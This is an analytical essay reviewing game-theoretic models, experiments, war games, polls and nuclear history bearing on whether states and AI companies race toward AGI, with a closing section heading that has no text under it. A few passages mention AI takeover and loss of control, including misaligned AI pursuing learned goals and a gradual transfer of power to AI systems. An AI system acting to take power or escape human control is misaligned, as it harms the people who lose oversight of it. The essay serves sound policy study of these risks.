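*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between ordinary and accelerated development. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets a payoff of A and the other gets B, which corresponds to L. If either country accelerates, the extra danger reduces both payoffs by c. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

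If a country accelerates and its rival does not, its chance of coming first rises from 0.5 to 1 − x. This gain is worth (0.5 − x) × (A − B), where A is the value of coming first and B is the value of coming second. If the gain is greater than the shared cost, c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is greater, mutual restraint is stable. With A at 100 and x at 0.3, restraint is stable only if c is above 2 when B is 90, but c must be above 18 when B is 10, so the greater fear of losing raises the required cost ninefold.

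Even when mutual restraint is stable, mutual acceleration is stable too. Once the rival accelerates, both countries bear c either way, so a country that holds back loses ground without avoiding any danger. Abraham and colleagues therefore strongly emphasize ways for each government to check what the other is doing.

The model also lets the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, because a country that cheats then gives up many rounds of those benefits. The model keeps the chance of arrival the same in every round, but comparing different chances suggests that an agreement would be easier to reach early than when both countries think AGI is a few months away. A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General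 Intelligence* (2026), adds catastrophic risks that accumulate over time and finds that these risks could also create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. They consider two states, each of which either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its work completely safe. They take the 15% from surveys of AI researchers and warn that such estimates are very uncertain. A state that pauses slows down but can still win. The outcome also depends on how far ahead one state is and on how uncertain the technology is, because racing is less likely to decide the result when nobody knows what it takes to build superintelligence.

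For two equally capable states and fairly low uncertainty, their formulas translate neatly into L:

- If L is below about 61, both states race. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Preemption".
- If L is between about 61 and 90, they are in a trust dilemma, and each does what it expects the other to do. They call this world "Trust".
- If L is above about 90, each pauses whatever the other does, which they call "Safe Harmony".

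Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two boundaries to about 43 and 68. In a fourth world, "Subversion", one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments may be moving towards a moratorium. They cite open letters by experts, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023 as signs that people now think losing control of AI would be worse than they used to think. But L measures a rival's victory against both catastrophe and the state's own victory. If officials have come to fear both catastrophe and the rival more, L may not have changed.

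### When a bigger disaster does not deter

In the models just described, both sides have a reason to stop if the possible catastrophe is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, two states are close to deploying AGI, and each must decide whether to go first. The state that goes first pays for the investment and takes most or all of the prize if the system is safe. If it isn't safe, both states suffer the same ruin.

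Each state compares leading with following. The expected loss from ruin is the same either way, so the decision depends only on the prize, the cost of the investment and the chance of success. Ruin also cancels out of the calculation of tolerated risk if the rival's project is exactly as dangerous as one's own. If p is the chance of ruin, winning is worth 100 and losing is worth L, then racing is worth (1 − p) × 100 and holding back is worth (1 − p) × L, so racing is better unless ruin is certain.

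Suppose the investment is 10, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cause each state a loss of 100, and the winner takes everything. A state will rush to deploy if the prize is worth more than 20, but once it counts its own expected losses from catastrophe, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because a state in it deploys while expecting to be worse off than if nobody had. If the loss from catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, the upper end of the region rises to 1,020 and the lower end stays at 20. In this version, greater danger doesn't make states more willing to race, but it widens the range of prizes for which they race despite expecting to be worse off.

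Danger does encourage racing if each state believes that it is the more careful one. In the same example, suppose a state gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. Deploying first then seems to cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10, enough to cover the whole investment. The state would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. People who are very worried about AI and confident in their own carefulness may therefore be the most eager to deploy first.

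Tan explains the disagreement with RAND by timing, since RAND's countries choose before a race begins and his are already in one. More exactly, the models differ over what happens when one side holds back. In RAND's model, too, the shared cost does not affect a country's choice if its rival is certain to accelerate, and Tan's states are in that position. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses while an equally able rival races still has about an 18% chance of winning, and winning safely prevents the catastrophe, so a state may pause alone if it fears catastrophe enough.

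Tan's assumption fits the last weeks before a deployment that the rival is about to make anyway. It is much less convincing for a government that has years to negotiate and whose rival might also prefer to stop. Even in those last weeks, the result depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the two states were sure to share the prize equally, neither would gain by going first. In the example, guaranteeing the second state about 45% of the prize would be enough to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two states combined. Tan also proposes making developers deposit a large sum and forfeit it if they deploy an uncertified system. The ideal sum, twice the cost of a global catastrophe to each state, is more than anyone could pay, but he argues that smaller sums would still help.

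### Whether rivals should see each other's progress

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously respond to each other as they choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

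Both firms race when the risk is low. If it is high, they can keep pace with safety research, and a race at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last. In one worked example, the leading firm earns slightly less by slowing down than by racing (0.3396 against 0.3448) if its rival will race regardless. If the rival is willing to reciprocate, the same slowdown begins a permanently safe arrangement that both firms prefer. As in a trust dilemma, the leader's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

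In Fudenberg and Koh's model, either racing or restraint can last between two boundaries. If the risk is constant whenever firms are ahead of safety research, these boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research, α is how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β is how much its rival's progress hurts it. More intense rivalry (a larger β) lowers the first boundary and leaves the second unchanged, which widens the range in which either outcome can last but does not by itself force anyone to race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, more enmity always means more danger. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reward restraint with restraint.

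Rivals can respond to cheating only if they can see it. If firms can hide their latest systems for a while, a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if the rival notices soon enough. This finding is relevant to automated AI research because a laboratory that keeps its best model for internal use is hiding the capability its rivals would need to see.

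This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest, but the teams in their model learn how capable everyone is and then make a single choice, so they can use the information only to decide whether to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. Tan expects monitoring both to lower risk and to raise it. Inspections let a state take its time while its rival is far from deployment, but news that the rival is nearly ready could set off a desperate sprint. Ideally, inspections would confirm that each side was respecting a limit without revealing how close either was to the goal, though in practice it may be hard to learn one without the other.

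*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, also shows that transparency can backfire. In its model, firms that stop never restart. The paper opens with a conversation at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would favour a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal.

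In the model, firms never go beyond a certain level of danger if they can see each other stop immediately and know each other to be rational. If they detect a stop slowly enough, both may continue until disaster is certain. Each firm may also suspect that the other will never stop. Firms always race to disaster when trust is low, but the chance that two rational firms do so becomes very small when trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If detection becomes faster still, stopping becomes safe for both.

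### How much speed comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the speed and risk of a race among three laboratories, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the laboratories compete, they cover this distance in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the probability would fall to about 4%.

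Apart from ordinary impatience, a laboratory hurries because it wants to win the commercial prize and because it bears only part of the danger it creates, since a catastrophe would also destroy its competitors' businesses. To compare these two motives, Gan removes them one at a time. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but this share depends on which motive is removed first. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

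The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Gan then chooses the strength of the contest so that the laboratories race at the assumed speed. The result is an estimate of how strong the desire to win would have to be to explain such a race. For some other inputs, such as a full-speed risk below about 12%, no strength of contest produces the assumed behaviour.

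In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint slows the race much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about a firm that slows down first. In their model, laboratories can see a rival slow down and then change course, while Gan's each choose one level of effort for the whole race. Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, where every laboratory publishes its discoveries immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, so all slow to the coordinated pace. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals, so the idea is harder to apply to competing states.

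### Who does the calculating

In all these models, each country or company has a single set of values and a single estimate of the risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that politicians, officials and companies also play "nested games" against one another, and that an American government facing a presidential election every four years may favour short-term decisions that harm the country's long-term interests. A rival's breakthrough before the election would hurt an administration immediately, but the administration would be out of office by the time of a catastrophe ten years later.

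People within a country can also disagree about what victory is worth. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligent system would have unprecedented power at home as well as abroad, probably more than democratic checks and balances could contain. Suppose that the president and an ordinary citizen both value a rival's victory at 50. The president values national victory at 100 and would accept a 50% risk of catastrophe to achieve it. The citizen, who might lose political freedom, values it at only 70 and would accept a 29% risk. A government hides this difference when it presents the level of risk it will accept as the national interest.

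Decision-makers' personal hopes can also raise the risk they will accept. In a comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, one reader suggested that superintelligence could let the people deciding whether to build it live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The post's writer doubted that government officials were thinking this way but said the heads of AI companies might be.

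The models of companies have a different weakness when applied to states. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that lose only their profits in a disaster, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else. A government has more reason than a company to count its citizens' lives, but it may also fear defeat more than a company fears a competitor. Replacing companies with states could therefore make restraint easier or harder to sustain.

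When a government accepts, say, a 20% risk of catastrophe, it usually does so through many separate decisions. Different departments decide on testing deadlines, export licences, security rules and military contracts, often using different estimates of the danger. Each decision may add so little risk that the official responsible can reasonably defend it, but the total may be more than any of them would have accepted if asked directly.

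## What experiments, war games, polls and nuclear history show

In the formal models, competitors weigh danger against the consequences of losing and respond to their rivals' actions. Researchers have partly tested whether people behave this way, using paid volunteers and war games, and pollsters have asked the public how much speed it would give up for safety. The development of the atomic bomb is a real case of a government racing to build a weapon that some of its own scientists briefly feared might destroy the world. Nobody has yet observed a government knowingly gamble on superintelligence, so the value of this evidence depends on how closely each setting resembles that decision.

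### Races between paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and told each to represent a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

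A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. For a player who had chosen Unsafe in every round, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The chance fell in proportion for players who had chosen Unsafe in fewer rounds.

The 338 players in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had wrongly predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. A player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, also did not predict how recklessly that player raced.

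The rules explain part of this. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always chooses Safe. A player who does the same will tie and earn 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once will win outright unless there is a setback, and the chance of that is only 10% even when the maximum risk is 90%, so the expected score is about 99 points. Being slightly less careful than the rival raises a player's expected score at every level of risk in the experiment. *Racing to the Precipice* describes the same temptation.

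The odds that a player would choose Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This fits a trust dilemma, but Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the pattern only after their original predictions had failed.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, the pattern tended to reverse, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

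The experiment has other limits. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so losing the race was safe and the players faced no shared catastrophe. Every player always had a rival, so the results can't show how much competition itself changed anyone's behaviour. The researchers also tested the risk levels at different times with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the group facing a 10% risk but 23% of the group facing a 60% risk, so the lower risk may not be the only reason the 10% group was more reckless.

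### Testing the frame itself

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that isolates the effect of race framing on officials. Such an experiment would give two randomly chosen groups of officials the same facts about a dangerous AI project. One group's briefing would describe a delay as losing ground to China, and the other's would not mention a race. Each official would then state the highest risk of catastrophe at which the project should go ahead. Without such an experiment, the claim that race talk makes officials accept more danger rests on theory, officials' statements and less rigorous evidence.

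Survey experiments on the public have studied similar choices but have not tested the race frame itself. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which people judged invented policies whose features varied at random. On average, people preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. The estimate for China pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). People in the experiment weighed safety against innovation, and less innovation is a milder sacrifice than defeat by a rival.

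Gallup asked Americans about rivals, but only in relation to weapons. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI, and 48% opposed it. When the question supposed that other countries had developed them first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. This large shift doesn't isolate the effect of framing, because Gallup did not randomly assign people to different versions of the question, and the second question changed the supposed facts as well as the description. Someone can reasonably want a weapon more when an enemy already has it, so an experiment on framing would have to hold the enemy's progress constant.

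### War games with experts and policymakers

War games put people in a position closer to a government's, with several goals and incomplete information about the other side. The best-documented war game about an AI race is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

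Four teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team takes up to two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or launching a cyberattack, and chooses which AI research to fund. It can keep some of these decisions secret. If a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, roughly what others call AGI, a dice roll partly determines whether the system is safe.

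No team in these games delayed deploying that system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Teams playing companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their research effort into capability and hurried to add the missing safety work at the end.

When all research in the game was public, the companies almost always raced to advance as fast as possible. In Gan's model, full openness slows laboratories down, but companies in the game could still compete for researchers and chips, and many later turned to secret research. Stolen models or methods could suddenly put a trailing team level with the leader.

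News that a rival was about to deploy was more dangerous. In quite a few games, the side in second place, usually a government allied with its country's companies, launched an attack to stop the leader. Players sometimes fought over Taiwan too. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for chips was the main reason for China's actions towards the island, including invasions to seize its chip factories. Losing those factories slowed AI development but did not stop it.

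In a few games, players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. Facilitators could then ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one well-resourced team cheated. Games went better when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. A pause before anyone reached AGI often prevented catastrophe, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues think such caution may be less realistic. Players' willingness to pause earlier is consistent with their refusal to delay at the end, because by then a rival was often ready to deploy too.

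Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to see guaranteeing the loser's independence as critical to a good outcome. Without that guarantee, the side that was behind had reason to treat its rival's success as the end of its own existence. The guarantee raises L, the value of losing the race, but it is hard to make credible because the winner could break it once nobody was strong enough to enforce it.

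These findings come from the recollections of three facilitators who designed the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They built the game to resemble a race, with conditions for winning and a last turn. A team that delays on the last turn never sees the benefit, and no player loses anything real in a catastrophe. The game is therefore poor evidence that governments will race, but somewhat better evidence of how people reason once they believe they are in a race.

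Most players were not officials. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. One might expect such players to be unusually cautious, which makes the absence of any delay more striking. But they were playing the leaders of companies and states, and their choices may have reflected how reckless they think those leaders are. For the same reason, the facilitators' impression that teams playing China took safety at least as seriously as teams playing America is weak evidence of how the Chinese government would act.

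RAND's exercises involve people closer to government. According to RAND's Girven, policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders played through nine crises in 52 two-hour sessions. They logged more than 1,400 player-hours, an average of about 13 people per session.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players advised the American president after learning that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company announced that it had already reached AGI and asked for the government's help.

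The players' advice depended heavily on how much they thought a lead would matter. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Others put safety first and were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

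This matches the models' predictions, but it doesn't show that one belief caused the other. People who already favour confronting China may find it easier to believe in a decisive lead. Predd and colleagues also describe the arguments but don't report how many players chose each option. Every session began with a Chinese crash programme, so no comparison group faced the same technology without a rival.

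RAND has also run an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which the players respond to rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of it. Randomly assigning officials to one crisis or the other, then giving them all the same decision about a risky American project, would come much closer to a test of race framing.

### Polls on speed and safety

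Americans consistently choose safety when pollsters set it against speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports on a nationally representative survey that Gallup conducted in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological competitiveness. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development, even if that meant fewer rules. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

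Vigers and Lall report that 85% of the same respondents thought a global contest for the most advanced AI had begun, and 79% considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many respondents must therefore have wanted both the lead and the rules. They may think that rules would slow development only a little, or that a lead is valuable but not worth every sacrifice.

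Other poll questions mention the rival more directly. Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose careful development and 2 in 10 chose rapid development. In March 2025, Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* found that 62% of voters wanted strict rules even if they slowed innovation, while 20% preferred fewer rules for the sake of innovation and competitiveness.

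The wording of these questions may favour caution, because few people will say they oppose making AI "safe and fair", the phrase Change Research used. In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults and had them consider an objection first. They were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals for domestic regulation. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so its result deserves less weight on its own, but it is close to the others.

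By 2026, most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. In February, 63% said it was advancing "too quickly" and 2% said "too slowly", according to *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026). An AP-NORC poll published in October put those shares at 64% and 8%. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), which presents the October poll, reports that 8 in 10 wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Slightly under half considered competing with China extremely or very important, according to the Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

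The government has ranked these goals differently. The 2025 Action Plan opens with the theme of global dominance, and Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of his handling of AI. But few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so voters who want more caution have no obvious party to support.

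The gap between the public and the government does not prove that race framing has distorted policy. Officials may have information that voters lack, and companies have their own reasons to lobby against rules. In the polls, "more slowly" could also mean anything from a month's delay to losing the lead to China, and none of the questions included a probability of catastrophe. The polls show that most Americans would give up some speed for safety, but not how much danger they would accept if convinced that the alternative was Chinese domination.

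### What the atomic bomb can and cannot teach

People who want a race to AGI often cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as a precedent. It began largely out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that fusion heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

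Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the theoretical work, took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior scientists. Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. His reported limit of three chances in a million puts a German victory at about 99.9997 on the 0-to-100 scale used for tolerated risk. Compton could dread a Nazi victory and still hold this view, because extinction would be so much worse than either side winning.

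The physicists did not, however, knowingly accept a risk of three in a million. Hans Bethe soon found flaws in Teller's reasoning, and the work continued. For the atmosphere to ignite, burning air would have to gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. In a 1946 report, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that the losses would be greater even on assumptions that favoured ignition, though they still recommended further study. Bethe later insisted that ignition was impossible and that there had never been a meaningful probability of it.

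This makes the episode a better example of how a project can judge its own danger than of a state tolerating catastrophic risk in order to win. A small group of scientists made the decision in secret, without outside review. They were right about the atmosphere, but bomb designers misjudged the 1954 Castle Bravo test in the Pacific. It produced an explosion of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what they had expected, because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react.

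The project also continued after the race that had started it was over. By late 1944, an American intelligence mission had found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place in July. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who left Los Alamos once he learned that the German threat had gone, later recalled that many of his colleagues stayed because they wanted to find out whether their theories were correct. Others, he said, thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

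The war with Japan was a strong reason to continue, and military planners had discussed a Japanese naval base as a possible target as early as May 1943. Some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union. By Rotblat's account, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The history shows that removing the original rival may not stop a race, because by then the work serves other purposes, but it doesn't show that momentum alone keeps a race going. Similarly, if China abandoned AGI, AI companies would still have customers and investors to satisfy.

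Governments tried to treat the bomb as a common danger. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but wanted inspections in place before it gave up its weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed first, and the plan failed. Later treaties restricted the testing and spread of nuclear weapons, while both sides built thousands more.

Rendall and colleagues think complacency helps explain why nuclear weapons do not alarm people more. Deterrence has worked so far, so states and societies behave as if it will work forever, although the researchers consider its eventual failure a statistical near-certainty. If the risk of nuclear war were a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one war would be about 63% over a century and almost 100% over a thousand years. The argument would fail if governments kept reducing the yearly risk fast enough.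 Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success in aligning AGI could produce the same complacency.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on control. A bomb doesn't pursue goals of its own, so the country that built it first could expect to keep its advantage. Only the fear of igniting the atmosphere resembled loss of control, since that disaster would have killed the winners along with everyone else, but physicists could settle that fear with an energy calculation. AI developers have no comparable calculation for determining what goals a system has learned or how it will behave once it is more capable than they are.

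Nuclear weapons are also easier to recognise as dangerous and to count. Hiroshima showed every government what an atomic bomb could do, and later agreements could limit missiles and bombers visible to satellites. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. They note that the same disbelief could make a preventive war less likely, since few leaders would attack a nuclear-armed country over a danger they did not think was real.

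## Whether a lead makes safety affordable

Some people who fear losing control of AI still want the United States to race, because they think only a country that is well ahead has time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a forecast of the next decade of AI that *Against racing to AGI* describes as reportedly influential in American policy circles. On this view, a laboratory with a rival close behind has no time to find out whether its next system is safe, but one with a healthy lead could spend some months on alignment and still finish first.

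Formal models give some support to the idea that a lead makes safety easier to maintain. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that when every team's capability is public, doubling the lead doubles the level of safety the leader can maintain without losing the race, up to complete safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told ChinaTalk that his support for export controls on chips did not conflict with his concern about a race, because he worried about what would happen if the United States and China were equally matched.

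### Why racing might reduce danger

A lead helps safety only if researchers can put the extra time to use. They may need advanced systems to learn how to align them, partly because results from weak systems often don't carry over to stronger ones, and partly because strong systems can do some of the research. In that case, slowing down early would delay alignment work too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

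Who would win instead also matters. In *Promethean Rivalry*, Bill Drexel argues that China would be less careful with AI or would use it for repression. Anthropic has also warned about repression, describing a world in which authoritarian governments shape the rules and the best models "enable automated repression at scale". These are separate reasons to race, because a careless rival makes a catastrophe more likely if the United States holds back, while a repressive rival makes losing worse even if its AI works as intended.

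Delay also does harm if it postpones medical advances. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This is a reason to develop AI quickly, but not a reason for any particular country to do it first, since a cure discovered in China would also save patients in the United States.

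In *Racing toward Clarity*, a chapter in the same 2025 collection as Fearon's, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress might even steady relations between the two countries. Rendall and colleagues cite the chapter for the idea that AGI might be less prone than people to the emotions and misjudgements that lead governments to misread each other. They add that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and might enable states to make binding commitments.

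Rendall and colleagues nevertheless expect a race to make war more likely, partly because AI capability is hard to count or measure. A state could enter a crisis without knowing that its rival's hackers had broken into its systems, so both sides might expect to win. A nuclear state that was falling behind might also let machines decide when to launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

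The benefits in this dispute come mostly from mature AI, and the dangers come mostly from the period before it. A race would shorten that period but make each year of it more dangerous. If slow development takes ten years with a 1% risk of war each year, the total risk is just under 10%. A three-year race would be safer only if its yearly risk stayed below about 3.3%. Nobody has good estimates for these numbers, so it is hard to say which side is right.

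### What a large lead could provoke

Katzke and Futerman argue that a healthy lead is itself a problem because it gives a rival reason to attack before the project is finished. They think a state can race without a significant risk of such a war only if its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean, do not know about the project, or believe that they might still win. But the argument for racing assumes that governments understand the stakes, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide. That leaves a close race, in which neither side has time to spare for safety.

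Advocates of racing have given rivals some reason to worry. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to make American dominance permanent.

A state that is far behind may also become more reckless, as the trailing state does in Roussel and colleagues' "Subversion" world. A large American lead would then make the American project safer but the Chinese one more dangerous.

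Katzke and Futerman also doubt that the time a lead provides would be useful. They argue that superintelligence would bring decisive military power only if its abilities grew extremely fast, because rivals could keep up with gradual growth. Theory suggests that the risk of losing control is also highest when growth is that fast. The leader could still use its lead by stopping before the rapid growth began, but it would have to recognise that the growth was coming.

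And alignment is only one of the problems. *Against racing to AGI* lists five kinds of catastrophe, meaning events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad:

- a takeover by misaligned AI
- the deliberate misuse of AI that obeys its owner
- a war to prevent a rival from getting AGI
- a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse
- a gradual transfer of power to AI systems, each of which does what its users want

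Suppose superintelligence posed five risks, including misalignment, each with an independent 5% chance of occurring. The total risk would be about 23%, and solving alignment completely would lower it only to about 19%. The real risks are surely not equal, and anyone who thinks misaligned AI is by far the largest will find this argument weak. It is stronger against the idea that a few months of technical work would make pursuing superintelligence safe.

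### If the rival would race regardless

*Against racing to AGI* presents the case for racing as a payoff table. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Only the order of these numbers matters. If the rival is certain to race, a state gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back, and the paper concedes that racing may then be warranted. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma implies the same.

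Several of the replies are weaker in this case. If the United States held back, there would still be a danger of preventive war, but it would be the country tempted to attack. Superintelligence would still concentrate power in a few people's hands, but those people would be foreign, and most Americans would probably rather risk their own government having that power.

Whether a lead reduces the danger of losing control depends on how much of it is spent on alignment. Suppose a hurried project in either country has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, and each month the Americans spend on alignment removes a tenth of their remaining risk. If they get six months ahead and spend all six on alignment, their risk falls to about 21%. If they spend none of that time on alignment, their risk stays at 40%.

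Even the 21% figure holds only if the rival's project then ends. If China continues and deploys its own system with a 40% risk, the chance that at least one project causes a catastrophe is about 53%, higher than if China had raced alone. Using a lead for alignment work therefore makes the world safer only if the winner can also stop the other project or make it safer, perhaps by sharing its safety methods. Stopping the other project by force would bring back the risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* similarly warns that these dangers could arise long after somebody first builds AGI.

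The critics' main answer is that a rival can change its decision to race. *Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence and offers of cooperation can bring this about. Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy. That was a reasonable view in December 2024, but it looks doubtful now that Anthropic and OpenAI use AI to speed up their research while selling AI to ordinary customers. If inspectors can't tell a dangerous project from a commercial one, the two governments will find it harder to trust each other.

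Even a state with a determined rival need not go as fast as possible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that the AI Futures Project would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed set on racing regardless, the group would have the United States resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China", while trying to slow China down.

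Aschenbrenner's argument requires a country to use its lead for safety, which means deliberately going slower than it could. But *Against racing to AGI* defines racing partly as avoiding anything that might slow one's own development. A government that consistently follows that rule will never use its lead this way. To make AI safer by racing, it would have to go as fast as it could for years and then slow down just when its goal seemed closest. None of the teams in the Intelligence Rising war games did this.

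### Amodei's call to slow down

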